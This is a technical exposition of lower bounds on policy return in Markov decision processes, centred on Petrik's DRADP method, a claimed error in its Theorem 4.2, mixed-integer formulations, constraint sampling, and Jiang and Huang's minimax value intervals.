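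A search over all policies gains nothing by accounting for the proportions in which a randomised policy mixes actions. If v is a subsolution for a randomised policy, then in each state at least one of the policy's actions satisfies the inequality on its own, because an average cannot exceed all the values being averaged. Choosing such an action in each state gives a deterministic policy with a bound at least as high. The proportions matter when the policy has to be randomised or when a baseline is randomised. For example, a treatment protocol that doctors apply differently is a randomised policy, so a bound on its return should account for how often they choose each treatment.

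### A limit on the policy loss

Exactness is rare in large problems, so the practical question is how much return the chosen policy can give up. The answer uses the Bellman residual of a function v, the difference v − Lv, where L takes the best action in each state. Only the optimal value function v* has a residual of zero everywhere. Write ‖x‖_∞ for the largest absolute entry of x. If π̄ has the highest bound, Theorem 4.1 of Petrik limits its loss to

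ρ* − ρ(π̄) ≤ (2/(1 − γ)) · min over representable v of ‖v − Lv‖_∞.

The theorem assumes that the search covers every policy that is greedy for some representable v. A policy is greedy for v if, in each state, it takes the action that maximizes the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state according to v.

To prove the theorem, fix a representable v, let ε = ‖v − Lv‖_∞, and let g be a greedy policy for v, so that L_gv = Lv. The function v exceeds L_gv by at most ε in any state. Lowering v by ε/(1 − γ) everywhere therefore turns it into a subsolution for g. This gives g a bound of at least α·v − ε/(1 − γ), and π̄ has a bound at least as high:

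ρ̃(π̄) ≥ α·v − ε/(1 − γ).

For the optimal policy, start from the identity ρ* = α·v + d_π*·(L_π*v − v)/(1 − γ), which holds for every function v. The optimal policy's actions cannot do better against v than the best ones, so L_π*v ≤ Lv, and Lv exceeds v by at most ε. The entries of d_π* sum to 1, which gives

ρ* ≤ α·v + ε/(1 − γ).

Subtracting the two inequalities yields ρ* − ρ̃(π̄) ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ). The true return ρ(π̄) is at least ρ̃(π̄), and v was arbitrary, so the theorem follows.

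Petrik's proof treats the two policies together. It replaces the optimal occupancy with the worst member of the greedy policy's admissible set, although that set usually excludes the optimal occupancy because it contains only vectors that use the greedy policy's actions. The theorem still holds because treating the policies separately gives the same constant. The separate treatment also proves slightly more than the theorem claims, since it shows that both the guaranteed return ρ̃(π̄) and the true return are within 2ε/(1 − γ) of the optimum. If the search stops η below the highest bound, this limit becomes 2ε/(1 − γ) + η.

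In the three-state example with only a constant feature, v equals x in every state. The best immediate reward is 1 in s0 and s2 and 10 in s1, so the residuals are 0.1x − 1, 0.1x − 10 and 0.1x − 1. The largest absolute residual is smallest at x = 55, where all three are 4.5 in absolute value, so the limit on the loss is 20 × 4.5 = 90. The method chooses (b, d) and loses 80. No policy can lose more than 80, so the limit is correct but uninformative. Adding the indicator of s2 as a feature leaves the limit at 90. Adding the indicator of s1 instead makes v* representable, so both the limit and the loss drop to 0.

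### Comparison with approximate policy iteration

Approximate policy iteration is the usual alternative. It alternates between approximating the value function of the current policy and switching to a policy that is greedy for the result. The classical guarantee, which Petrik uses for comparison, is

limsup ‖v* − v_π_k‖_∞ ≤ (2γ/(1 − γ)²) · limsup ε_k,

where π_k is the policy at step k, ε_k is the largest error in approximating its value function, and limsup denotes the worst level to which a sequence keeps returning. For γ = 0.99 the factor is 19,800, against 200 in Theorem 4.1. If rewards lie between 0 and R, no policy can earn more than R/(1 − γ) in total, or 100R here. Value errors as small as 1% of R therefore already allow a loss of 198R, more than there is to lose.

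The square reflects how these methods behave, not just a weakness of the analysis. *Policy Search* (2013) reports that the bound cannot be improved for approximate dynamic programming, and that the only known remedy was policies that change over time. *Performance Bounds for Lambda Policy Iteration* (2007) notes that the bound may improve by a factor of 1/(1 − γ) if the sequence of policies converges, which is not guaranteed.

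Petrik lists further advantages of Theorem 4.1. It bounds the expected loss from the given start distribution rather than the loss from the worst starting state, it holds after a finite computation, and its error term involves the best representable function rather than the worst approximation made during the computation. However, one of the two error terms is a residual and the other is a distance between value functions. Petrik and Zilberstein connect them by proving that the smallest residual is at most 1 + γ times the distance from v* to the nearest representable function. This conversion at most doubles the bound, so most of the advantage remains when γ is close to 1.

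The factor 2/(1 − γ) is older than DRADP, and its derivation does not use occupancy frequencies. For any function v, every policy greedy with respect to v loses at most 2‖v − Lv‖_∞/(1 − γ), even from the worst starting state. Petrik and Zilberstein credit this result to Williams and Baird (1994). Their method uses it by searching for the representable function with the smallest residual, and achieves the limit of Theorem 4.1 in the stronger, worst-case sense. The improvement over policy iteration therefore comes from solving one global optimisation problem, which they prove to be NP-hard, instead of iterating. DRADP contributes a lower bound for each policy, which an owner can compare with the baseline.

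### Averaging the error over states

The largest residual is a harsh measure if v is wrong in only a few states that no policy visits often. Theorem 4.4 of Petrik replaces it with a weighted average, under an assumption about the transitions. There must be a distribution μ over states and a constant C, the concentration coefficient, such that

P(s, a, s′) ≤ C·μ(s′) for all states s and s′ and every action a.

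A small C means that every action scatters the process over many states. The flow equations then limit the time that any policy can spend in a state:

d_π(s) ≤ (1 − γ)α(s) + γC·μ(s) ≤ C·σ(s), where σ = (1 − γ)α + γμ.

The last step uses C ≥ 1, which follows because the transition probabilities and μ each sum to 1. Adding the cap d(s) ≤ C·σ(s) to the admissible set keeps the true occupancy in it and can only raise the bound. The two halves of the previous proof go through with C·σ(s) as the weight on the residual in state s, and for the policy with the highest capped bound they give

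ρ* − ρ(π̄) ≤ (2C/(1 − γ)) · min over representable v of Σ_s σ(s)·|v(s) − (Lv)(s)|.

As an invented example, suppose γ = 0.9, μ is uniform over 1,000 states, and C = 2. Let v have a residual of 1 in one state, −1 in another and 0 elsewhere, and suppose neither of those two states can be a starting state. Theorem 4.1 then bounds the loss by 20, and the weighted version bounds it by 0.072.

The definition of the cap in Petrik's paper omits C and requires d(s) ≤ σ(s). This cannot be the right condition for the theorem, because d and σ both sum to 1. d can be at or below σ in every state only if the two are equal, so the cap would exclude almost every true occupancy. In the three-state example, the smallest possible C is 2, with μ divided equally between s1 and s2, so σ is 0.1 in s0 and 0.45 in each of the others. With a constant feature and the cap as printed, the "lower bounds" for (a, c), (a,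 d), (b, c) and (b, d) are 45, 49.5, 46 and 50.5. The last is the highest of the four and exceeds the true return of (b, d) by 40.5. The lemma that accompanies the definition uses C·σ, as do Petrik and Subramanian, so the omission looks like a slip of notation, but anyone who implements the printed definition would lose the guarantee.

With C restored, the limit in this example is 162, which is worse than the 90 from Theorem 4.1. Deterministic transitions are the unfavourable case. *Performance Bounds in Lp norm for Approximate Value Iteration* (Munos, 2007) gives a chain of states in which C equals the number of states, so averaging the error does not help. The same paper defines a second coefficient, based on where the process spends its discounted future instead of where a single step can lead, which can stay small in the same chain. *Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes* (2014) compares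 algorithms by the coefficients in their guarantees. One of these coefficients involves only the occupancy of the optimal policy, a much weaker condition than one on all policies, but it too can be infinite.

Underestimating the coefficient C is also a safety risk, because it can exclude the true occupancy from the admissible set, and the computed bound may then exceed the policy's return. Petrik remarks that C must be known in advance and cannot be estimated from samples. Theorem 4.1 does not require knowing C.

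### An error in Theorem 4.2

Petrik's remaining theorem about the loss looks the strongest, because it contains no factor of 1/(1 − γ) at all. It asserts that

ρ* − ρ(π̄) ≤ min { α·(v* − v) : v representable and v ≤ v* in every state }.

The three-state example refutes this claim. If it were true, a representable function that stays below v* and comes close to it in the starting states would guarantee a good policy, whatever its errors elsewhere. With only a constant feature, v = 90 is representable and never exceeds v*, which is 90, 100 and 90 in the three states. The process starts in s0, where the two functions agree, so the theorem's bound on the loss is 0. Yet the method chooses (b, d) and loses 80. The loss grows without limit as the reward in s1 increases. If that reward is R per step, with R at least 10, the bound is still 0, but the actual loss is 9R − 10.

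The proof correctly bounds the loss by ρ* − ρ̃(π*) and writes ρ̃(π*) as the highest α·v among representable subsolutions for the optimal policy, the functions with (I − γP_π*)v ≤ r_π*. It then multiplies both sides of this inequality by the inverse of I − γP_π* and wrongly treats the result, v ≤ v*, as an equivalent condition. Every subsolution does satisfy v ≤ v*, because the inverse has no negative entries and multiplying by it preserves the inequality. The converse fails because I − γP_π* has negative entries, so multiplying by it may not preserve the inequality. For example, the constant function 90 lies below v*, but it is not a subsolution because in s0 it would have to satisfy 90 ≤ 0.9 × 90 = 81.

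The lemma cited for this step supports only the valid direction. Munos states the corresponding fact for general matrices as a one-way implication, and Petrik and Zilberstein do the same for functions that bound v* from above. Because the proof treats the conditions as equivalent, it minimizes over a larger set that includes functions that are not subsolutions, so the minimum can be too small.

The version Petrik published at the 2012 International Conference on Machine Learning contains the same theorem, with the same condition v ≤ v*, and refers readers to the extended version for the proof. It also omits C from the occupancy cap. Neither point appears to have a published erratum.

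The error does not affect the lower bound or the acceptance test. But someone who relies on Theorem 4.2 to judge whether the features are good enough would wrongly conclude here that a single constant suffices.

Stopping the proof one step earlier gives a correct statement:

ρ* − ρ(π̄) ≤ min { α·(v* − v) : v representable and v ≤ r_π* + γP_π*v in every state }.

With a constant feature, the best subsolution for the optimal policy is v = 0, and the limit on the loss is 90. If there are several optimal deterministic policies, the inequality holds for each, so the smallest limit applies. Adding the indicator of s1 as a feature gives a limit of 80 for (a, d) and 0 for (a, c), and the actual loss is 0.

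A function that is merely below v* can still be useful after a correction. Let δ be the largest difference between v* and v. Then v exceeds r_π* + γP_π*v by at most γδ in any state, and lowering v by γδ/(1 − γ) turns it into a subsolution. The loss is therefore at most

α·(v* − v) + γδ/(1 − γ).

The bound in Theorem 4.2 includes only the first term. For v = 90 in the example, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.9 × 10/0.1 = 90. The second term contains the factor 1/(1 − γ) that the theorem seemed to remove, and this factor multiplies the worst error over all states, including states far from where the process starts.

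Petrik and Subramanian use the correct condition in their analysis of state aggregation, the special case in which the features are indicators of groups of states. If some representable function is within ε of the optimal values everywhere, lowering it by (1 + γ)ε/(1 − γ) produces a subsolution, and the loss relative to the best policy that takes the same action throughout each group is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). Ordinary aggregation averages over the states in a group instead of assuming the worst one. Its loss bound is 4γε/(1 − γ)², and they cite earlier work showing that this bound cannot be improved. For γ = 0.9, the two bounds are 20ε and 360ε. The larger loss can occur when ordinary aggregation overestimates a poor policy.

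The experimenters tested this on a simulated pendulum that a controller must keep upright, with a discount factor of 0.99. Both forms of aggregation solved the standard problem reliably. The experimenters then added a reward for letting the pendulum tilt almost to the point of falling, which only a suboptimal policy could collect. As they varied the size of this reward, the policies computed from the lower bound were more stable than those from ordinary aggregation.

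## Searching for the policy with the highest bound

The limits on policy loss apply to the policy with the highest bound, so using them requires finding that policy. In the three-state example, this means comparing four bounds, but larger problems have far too many policies to solve a linear program for each.

### From a linear to a bilinear program

For a fixed policy, the bound is the lowest return among the admissible occupancies. Choosing the policy as well puts this minimum inside a maximum, a form that standard solvers do not accept. Duality removes the nesting. The dual of the inner program is itself a maximisation, so a single program can choose the policy and the dual variables together. Petrik writes it as follows:

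maximise α·v − Σ π(s, a)·λ(s, a), summed over all states and actions,

subject to

- v = Φx,
- (1 − γ)·λ(s, a) ≥ v(s) − r(s, a) − γ·Σ_s′ P(s, a, s′)·v(s′) and λ(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state and action,
- Σ_a π(s, a) = 1 in every state, and π(s, a) ≥ 0.

The vector x holds the feature weights, v is the resulting value function, and π(s, a) is the probability of taking action a in state s. The variable λ(s, a) is the penalty for violating the subsolution inequality, and the objective weights this penalty by π(s, a).

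The program is linear when π is fixed, because the probabilities are then known numbers. When π is also a variable, the objective contains products of π and λ, so the program is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in either group of variables when the other is held fixed. It is also separable, because no constraint contains both π and λ.

Separability allows a simple search that fixes a policy and solves for v and λ, then fixes those values and picks the action with the lowest penalty in each state, and repeats. Petrik and Zilberstein use this alternating search on an earlier bilinear program. The objective never gets worse and the search stops after finitely many rounds, but it may not find the best solution.

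In the three-state example, with a constant and the indicator of s1 as features, suppose the search starts at (b, d). The linear program sets v to 10 in s0 and s2. The value of s1 does not affect the objective, so the solver may return any number up to 100 for it. If the solver returns 0, actions a and c each get a penalty of 10/0.1 = 100, and the search stops at (b, d) with a bound of 10. If it returns 100, no action has a penalty, and breaking the ties in favour of the greedy actions leads to (a, c) and a bound of 90.

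### Why a deterministic greedy policy is enough

For a given v, the smallest penalty the constraints allow is

λ(s, a) = max{0, v(s) − r(s, a) − γ·Σ_s′ P(s, a, s′)·v(s′)}/(1 − γ).

The greedy action maximises the terms subtracted from v(s), so it has the lowest penalty in the state. Moving all the probability to that action cannot lower the objective, and the choice in each state is independent of the others. Applied to the v of a best solution, this step produces a deterministic policy that is greedy for a representable value function and still has the highest bound. This is the main content of Petrik's Theorem 3.6 and of part (i) of Theorem 5.1.

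The argument holds only if every greedy policy is available. An owner may want the same action throughout a group of states, perhaps to keep a treatment protocol simple, and can impose this with equations π(s, a) = π(s′, a). The best policy that satisfies them may not be greedy. Some best policy is still deterministic, because ρ̃(π) is the largest of a family of functions that are linear in π. Such a function is convex and reaches its maximum at a corner of the set of policies, where every probability is 0 or 1. A convex function can also have many local maxima, so a local search can get stuck.

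Part (ii) of Theorem 5.1 adds that some best solution incurs no penalties at all. As in the repair of functions that fail the subsolution test, lowering v by a constant removes the violations at no net cost. The whole search therefore reduces to

max over π of ρ̃(π) = max { α·v : v representable and v ≤ Lv in every state }.

The problem is hard because the condition v ≤ Lv requires the inequality to hold for at least one action in each state. The functions that satisfy it do not form a convex set, so linear programming no longer applies. In the example, the function with values 10, 0 and 10 in s0, s1 and s2 satisfies the condition through actions b and d, and the function with values 90, 100 and 90 satisfies it through a and c. Their average is 50 in every state, which violates the condition in s0, where a supports a value of only 45 and b only 46. If the features could represent every function,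 the maximum would be α·v*, which an ordinary linear program can compute. The difficulty arises because the features tie the values of different states together.

### Replacing the products by linear inequalities

Since some best policy is deterministic, the program can restrict each π(s, a) to 0 or 1. The product π(s, a)·λ(s, a) is then either 0 or λ(s, a), and linear inequalities can express that choice. Let τ be a number that no penalty exceeds. Neither 1 − π(s, a) nor τ − λ(s, a) is negative, so

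(1 − π(s, a))·(τ − λ(s, a)) ≥ 0, or π(s, a)·λ(s, a) ≥ λ(s, a) − τ·(1 − π(s, a)).

Petrik replaces each product by a new variable z(s, a) and solves

maximise α·v − Σ z(s, a)

subject to z(s, a) ≥ λ(s, a) − τ·(1 − π(s, a)), z(s, a) ≥ 0 and π(s, a) ∈ {0, 1}, together with the earlier constraints. For a chosen action, z must be at least λ. For any other action the right-hand side is at most 0, so z can be 0. The objective subtracts z and therefore pushes it down to exactly the product.

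The result is a mixed-integer linear program, for which powerful commercial solvers exist. The inequalities belong to a standard set named after McCormick, which also includes upper limits on the product, but these are not needed here. *Integer programming for weakly coupled stochastic dynamic programs with partial information* (2020) takes the same two steps, using deterministic policies and then McCormick inequalities, for problems in which the decision maker sees only part of the state.

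Petrik assumes that τ is given. If τ is too small, the program understates the bound, but the guarantee still holds because z is never below the true product when π is 0 or 1. In the example with the indicator of s1, the unused actions b and d have penalties of 80 at the best solution. With τ = 50, the program would still choose (a, c) but report a bound of 60 instead of 90. An owner whose baseline returns 82 would then reject a good policy, unless they evaluated (a, c) again with its own linear program.

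If τ is too large, the search slows down. Solvers begin by allowing fractional values of π, and when two actions each have probability ½, penalties of up to τ/2 have no effect. The solver's estimate of what is achievable is then far too high, and it must examine more combinations to lower it.

Programs over occupancies have a natural limit instead. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), which searches for policies small enough to read as decision trees, uses 1/(1 − γ), the occupancy of a state that the process starts in and never leaves. When occupancies are scaled to sum to 1, the limit is 1. No such universal limit exists for τ, because penalties also depend on v.

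Any separable bilinear program can be converted into a mixed-integer program by a generic method, but for their earlier method Petrik and Zilberstein found that the resulting program grew quadratically in size and its fractional version was very loose. The compact form with τ made it possible to solve problems orders of magnitude larger.

### Hardness and early stopping

Finding the smallest Bellman residual is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Petrik and Zilberstein prove this by encoding a logic problem as a decision process. The problem is a list of clauses, each containing three statements, at least one of which must be true. Each clause becomes a state with three actions, one per statement. A single feature takes opposite signs in the states for a statement and its negation, so the two states cannot both have a high value. The residual can be small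 only if some assignment of true and false to the statements satisfies every clause.

Petrik infers that DRADP is just as hard, because it generalises the earlier method. The program's size depends on the number of features and sampled state-action pairs, since an implementation needs one weight per feature, plus one penalty and one binary choice per sampled pair. If the owner of a warehouse with 10²⁰ states samples 500 pairs, the program has 500 binary choices. It is small enough to write down, but solving it can still take time exponential in the number of binary choices.

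The owner does not have to wait for the best solution. Every policy π with any v and λ that meet the constraints satisfies

α·v − Σ π(s, a)·λ(s, a) ≤ ρ̃(π) ≤ ρ(π),

so whatever the solver has found when time runs out comes with a valid guarantee, provided that the program includes the inequalities of all states. If the alternating search stops at (b, d), it correctly reports a bound of 10, and an owner whose baseline returns 82 keeps the baseline. Stopping early can cost an improvement but cannot cause a decline. A mixed-integer solver also reports an upper limit on the best objective, and the difference from the solution in hand is the extra term in the limit on policy loss.

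Petrik calls NP-completeness a favourable property compared with policy iteration methods that may never converge. This is a weak advantage, since trying every deterministic policy in turn also finishes eventually. Being able to stop the search at any time with a valid bound is more useful.

### Programs that overestimate, and programs that minimise the worst error

Approximate linear programming (ALP) avoids the hard search by restricting the standard linear program for an optimal policy to representable functions. It minimises c·v subject to v ≥ Lv, where c gives each state a positive weight, and returns a policy that is greedy for the solution. The inequality must hold for every action instead of at least one, which keeps the program linear but makes the solution an upper bound on v*. De Farias and Van Roy's *Approximate Dynamic Programming via Linear Programming* uses costs, so its solution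 is a lower bound on cost.

They proved that, in suitably weighted norms, the error of this function is at most a constant times the error of the best representable one. For a family of queueing networks, the constant does not grow with the number of queues. They also tested the method on a network of eight queues, fitting 47 weights with 5,000 sampled states. In simulation, the average number of waiting jobs was more than 10% lower under the resulting policy than under the best of three simple scheduling rules. The theorem bounds the error of the value function, but they left open how that error affects the return of the greedy policy. Desai, Farias and Moallemi (2012), in *Approximate Dynamic Programming*, ask whether the program should be limited to one-sided approximations.

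Petrik and Zilberstein's earlier method, approximate bilinear programming (ABP), searches for the smallest residual. It needs no state weights, and its robust version ignores the start distribution. Applying the alternating search to ABP gives a form of approximate policy iteration that always converges. When they tested this on a simulated car that has to rock its way up a hill, the largest residual with 100 features averaged 0.21 over five runs, compared with 13 for ALP. But a small residual does not ensure a high return. They note that on a chain of 200 states, ALP and ordinary policy iteration could lose less return than ABP despite much larger residuals.

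The three-state example separates the methods:

| Features | DRADP | ALP | ABP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | (b, d), return at least 10 | (b, d), estimated return 100 | (b, d), loss at most 90 |
| Constant and indicator of s1 | (a, c), return at least 90 | (a, c), estimated return 90 | (a, c), loss at most 0 |
| Constant and indicator of s2 | (b, d), return at least 10 | (a, c), estimated return 100 | (b, d), loss at most 90 |

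With the indicator of s2, ALP finds the best policy and DRADP finds the worst, so searching for the highest lower bound does not always lead to a better policy. But ALP gives the same value, 100, for (b, d), which returns 10, and for (a, c), which returns 90, so an owner with a baseline of 82 could not tell from that value which switch was safe. The owner can still use ALP to find (a, c) and then compute that policy's lower bound with other features. Adding the indicator of s1 gives a lower bound of 90.

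DRADP's closest forerunner is a program in the preprint *Global Optimization for Value Function Approximation* (Petrik and Zilberstein, 2010). It weights each penalty by an upper limit on the time any policy spends in the state. If that limit is the total time, the objective is the same as DRADP's. The program still requires v ≥ Lv, which DRADP drops. In the example with only a constant feature, this requirement forces v up to 100. The penalties of (b, d) then add up to 180, so the bound is −80. Without the requirement, the bound is 10. The 2011 journal version omits this program.

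### The experiments of 2012

Petrik tested DRADP on two small problems, solving the mixed-integer program with the commercial solver CPLEX, and compared it with ALP, ABP and least-squares policy iteration (LSPI), a form of approximate policy iteration that works from recorded transitions. All methods had a limit of 60 seconds.

In the inverted pendulum problem, a cart balances a pole by pushing left, pushing right or doing nothing, with random noise in the force. Every method used the same 10 features, nine bell-shaped functions of the pole's angle and speed plus a constant. Petrik measured how many steps each policy kept the pole up, capped at 3,000 and averaged over five runs. DRADP did very well even with few samples, clearly outperformed LSPI and hardly varied between runs. ALP and ABP did poorly, and ABP got worse as the number of samples grew, which Petrik attributes to more conservative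 bounds and harder optimisation. The choice of features partly explains the gap, since ABP had done well on the pendulum a year earlier with 100 bell-shaped functions. However, Petrik reports that even the better results from larger feature sets did not match DRADP's.

The other problem was a chain of 30 states with actions left and right, each of which moves the wrong way 10% of the time. State 20 gives a reward of 10. State 3 gives a reward of 4 but lies between two states with rewards of −50. The features were 10 polynomials, which are too smooth to follow such abrupt changes. Over 1,000 randomly chosen start distributions, DRADP significantly outperformed the other methods, including a simple version of LSPI. As described, the experiment varied only the start distribution on this one chain, which suits DRADP because, unlike robust ABP, it takes that distribution into account.

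Petrik presents both results as graphs and gives no exact returns in the text. The experiments measure how good the chosen policies were, but neither compares the computed bound with the true return or applies an acceptance test against a baseline, so they provide little evidence about safety.

Petrik reformulated the bilinear program as a mixed-integer linear program partly because few industrial solvers, if any, could handle it directly, but solvers have since improved. Gurobi's *Non-Convex Quadratic Optimization* (2022) presents a bilinear solver, introduced in Gurobi 9.0, that finds global optima. For version 11.0, Gurobi reported a speed-up over version 10.0 of 2.3 times on non-convex quadratic problems with integer variables, 5.8 times on the hard ones, and 8.6% on mixed-integer linear programs. None of these figures concerns DRADP.

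A search of preprints for the method's name found only Petrik's own paper and no replication or larger test, though it could have missed work that uses the method under another name. Petrik and Subramanian's 2014 pendulum experiments come closest to such a test, but they tested a related bound for merged states.

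## Computing the bound from sampled data

DRADP's guarantee needs an inequality for every state, but records provide inequalities only for the states that appear in them. Suppose the only feature is the constant and the records cover only s1. The program for (a, c) then contains the single inequality x ≤ 10 + 0.9x and gives a supposed lower bound of 100, but the policy's true return is 90. The bound is too high because the program allows only the occupancy that spends all the time in s1, while the true occupancy spends a share of 0.1 in s0.

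The same thing happens to the other policies, because s1 behaves identically under all of them. Policy (b, d) also gets a "lower bound" of 100, although it returns 10. An owner whose baseline returns 82 would accept (b, d) and lose 72.

Extra features make this worse. A new feature can raise the bound only as far as the true return when every state is present, but it can raise the bound further when states are missing. For example, with policy (b, c), an indicator for each state and no records of s2, the program has no finite maximum, because nothing limits v(s2) and v(s0) only has to stay below 1 + 0.9·v(s2). A missing state is harmless if the policy never enters it, as with s2 under (a, d).

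Petrik does not analyse the sampling step, arguing that the sampling error can be added to the error bounds, as in approximate linear programming. That is reasonable for a limit on policy loss. But for the acceptance test, the owner has to subtract the sampling error from the computed bound, which requires knowing how large the error is.

### What constraint sampling guarantees

A theorem by de Farias and Van Roy, which *Linear Programming for Large-Scale Markov Decision Problems* (2014) restates, explains why sampling inequalities works. Suppose a program has K unknowns, and inequalities are drawn at random from the full list according to some distribution. If the number drawn is of the order of K·log(1/δ)/ε, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every solution that satisfies the drawn inequalities also satisfies all but a fraction ε of the full list, measured by the same distribution. The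 number of draws needed does not depend on the length of the full list, so sampling is feasible even for the warehouse with 10²⁰ states.

The remaining share ε can still do a lot of damage. For any function v, the identity behind DRADP gives

α·v = ρ(π) + d_π·(v − L_πv)/(1 − γ).

The computed number therefore exceeds the return by at most the average violation divided by 1 − γ, where the average weights each state by the share of time the policy spends there. In the example, v = 100 violates the inequality for s0 by 10, and the policy (a, c) spends a share of 0.1 of its time in s0, so the excess is 0.1 × 10/0.1 = 10.

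If the owner could sample inequalities from the policy's own occupancy, and no violation exceeded M, the excess would be at most εM/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1, and values between 0 and 100, a violation can be as large as 100. An ε of 1% then allows an excess of 100, the entire range of possible returns. Reducing that limit to 1 requires a hundred times as many samples.

Drawing from the right distribution is also difficult. The guarantee for approximate linear programming uses a distribution that depends on the optimal policy. *On Sample Complexity of Projection-Free Primal-Dual Methods for Learning Mixture Policies* (2019) points out that nobody knows this policy in advance. *A Linearly Relaxed Approximate Linear Program for Markov Decision Processes* (2017) adds that the guarantee extends to other distributions but weakens as they diverge from the ideal one, and that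 this mismatch is generally uncontrolled. A lower bound on return needs samples from the occupancy of the policy being evaluated, which changes whenever the search moves to another policy. *Approximate Dynamic Programming via a Smoothed Linear Program* (2009) allows a limited amount of constraint violation, and the number of states its program must sample grows linearly with the number of features and need not depend on the total number of states. But its guarantee concerns the quality of the approximation and does not make the result a lower bound.

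This theory assumes that each sampled inequality is exact, which requires knowing the probability of every possible next state. A record contains only one next state. If an action leads to a good state nine times in ten and to a disaster otherwise, a single record will usually show the good state, and an inequality built from it will make the action look much better than it is. Methods that use records therefore average over many of them instead of imposing one inequality per record.

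### Two lower bounds from one expression

Jiang and Huang (2020), in *Minimax Value Interval for Off-Policy Evaluation and Policy Optimization*, derive such a method. Off-policy evaluation estimates one policy's return from data that other policies produced. They mostly assume unlimited data, so all averages are exact, and ask what goes wrong when the approximations are imperfect.

Let q_π(s, a) be the return from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. For any function q of states and actions, write q(s, π) for its average over the actions that π takes in s, and q(α, π) for the average of q(s, π) over the starting states. Let d_D(s, a) be the share of the data with state s and action a. The density ratio w_π = d_π/d_D then says how much more often the policy visits a pair than the data do. For a record with reward r and next state s′, define the error

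e_q = r + γq(s′, π) − q(s, a).

Jiang and Huang combine a candidate value function q and a candidate density ratio w in one expression. With occupancies that sum to 1, it reads

L(w, q) = q(α, π) + E[w(s, a)·e_q]/(1 − γ),

where E denotes the average over the data. The first term is the return according to q, and the second corrects it by the weighted errors.

This expression equals the true return whenever either q or w is correct. If q = q_π, the Bellman equation makes the average error zero for every pair, so the correction is zero for any w and the first term is ρ(π). If w = w_π, the weights turn the average over the data into an average over the policy's occupancy. The flow equations then cancel every term that contains q, which leaves d_π·r/(1 − γ) = ρ(π) for any q.

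Neither q_π nor w_π is known, so the analyst chooses a class Q of candidate value functions and a class W of candidate density ratios. Suppose that Q contains q_π. For any w, the smallest L(w, q) over Q cannot exceed L(w, q_π), which is ρ(π). Every w therefore yields a lower bound, and the analyst can take the highest. If W contains w_π instead, the same argument works with the roles of w and q exchanged. The two lower bounds are

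ρ̃_Q = max over w of min over q of L(w, q),

ρ̃_W = max over q of min over w of L(w, q).

| Bound | Never exceeds the return if | Equals the return if, in addition |
|---|---|---|
| ρ̃_Q | q_π is in Q, or is a mixture of functions in Q | w_π is in W |
| ρ̃_W | w_π is in W, or is a mixture of functions in W | q_π is in Q |

The bound's validity depends on the class over which the expression is minimised, and its tightness depends on the class over which the expression is maximised. Enlarging the minimisation class makes the bound safer but lower, while enlarging the maximisation class makes it higher.

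Upper bounds follow by exchanging minimum and maximum. If both classes are convex and compact, a minimax theorem shows that the upper bound that relies on Q equals ρ̃_W and the upper bound that relies on W equals ρ̃_Q, so the two intervals have the same endpoints in reverse order. The analyst can use the smaller number as the lower bound and the larger as the upper bound without knowing which class is correct. The resulting interval is valid if at least one class contains the truth, and the order of the two numbers shows which class is wrong. If both classes are wrong, the interval may miss the true return, and the order is not a reliable guide to which class is wrong.

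Policy (b, c), which returns 82, illustrates both cases. Suppose there is plenty of data on every state, Q contains only the constants between 0 and 100, and W contains all non-negative ratios that average 1. A constant cancels out of L, which leaves ten times the weighted average reward. The rewards are 1, 10 and 0, so ρ̃_W is 0 and ρ̃_Q is 100. W contains the true ratio but Q does not contain the true value function, so 0 is a valid lower bound and 100 is not. Now let Q contain all functions with values between 0 and 100, and let W contain only the ratio for a policy that spends equal time in the three states. Then ρ̃_Q is −230, which is valid but too low to be useful, and ρ̃_W is about 303, three times the highest return possible from any start.

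Small errors in a class have a limited effect on the bound. If some function in Q is within ε of q_π everywhere, and the ratios in W are non-negative and average 1, Jiang and Huang's first theorem implies that ρ̃_Q exceeds the return by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the bound can be up to 200 too high.

DRADP's bound is of the type ρ̃_W, where W consists of the admissible occupancies divided by d_D. The bound of 0 just computed for (b, c) is DRADP's bound with a constant feature. DRADP's W contains the true density ratio by construction, which other methods have to assume, but this requires exact transition probabilities and some data on every pair that the policy visits. If a visited pair is missing from the data, d_D is 0 there and the density ratio does not exist, so no class can contain it, which is why (a, c) got a false bound of 100.

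A bound like ρ̃_Q still holds when data are missing. If the data cover only s1 and Q contains all functions with values between 0 and 100, ρ̃_Q for (a, c) is 0, because the worst candidate assigns a value of 0 to s0. Jiang and Huang therefore recommend ρ̃_Q for choosing a policy when the data have gaps. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that evaluation alone needs coverage only along the path of the policy being evaluated.

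Neural networks, the usual choice for both classes, do not form convex classes, so exchanging the minimum and maximum can change the value. Exchanging them in ρ̃_Q gives a number that is at least as high, and so appears to be a better lower bound. This bound is valid if Q contains q_π, but it is no longer enough for a mixture of functions in Q to equal q_π. Jiang and Huang prove this with a three-state process and a class of two functions, one slightly too high and the other slightly too low in a single state. The average of the two functions is q_π, but the exchanged bound is higher than the true return.

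### The CartPole test

They tested these predictions on CartPole, a simulated cart that balances a pole, with γ = 0.99. They made the reward depend on the pole's angle and added a little noise to the motion, because many policies score alike under the standard reward. The policy under evaluation and the one that collected the data both chose actions randomly, but they differed in how strongly they favoured actions with high estimated value. Most experiments used 200 recorded runs of up to 1,000 steps, and all results are averages over ten random seeds.

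When the network for q was small, ρ̃_W was the lower of the two numbers. Enlarging that network while keeping everything else fixed reversed the order, as the theory predicts when the class Q goes from poor to adequate. The order also reversed when the evaluated policy differed strongly from the data-collecting policy, which makes the density ratio hard to represent.

Jiang and Huang's interval was much shorter than one derived from an earlier method with the same classes, but they advise caution about this comparison. The earlier interval's length is proportional to a scale parameter for W, which they had set high to keep their own optimisation stable and did not tune for the earlier method.

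With few data, the interval often missed the true return, as expected from a theory that ignores sampling error. To account for this error, they used the bootstrap, which imitates the variation between datasets by drawing records from the existing one with replacement. They drew 20 such datasets, computed the interval for each, and kept the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound. The resulting interval contained the true return in all ten runs of each setting and was only moderately longer than the original, especially with larger samples. However, an interval that misses a quarter of the time would still contain the true return in all ten runs about 6% of the time.

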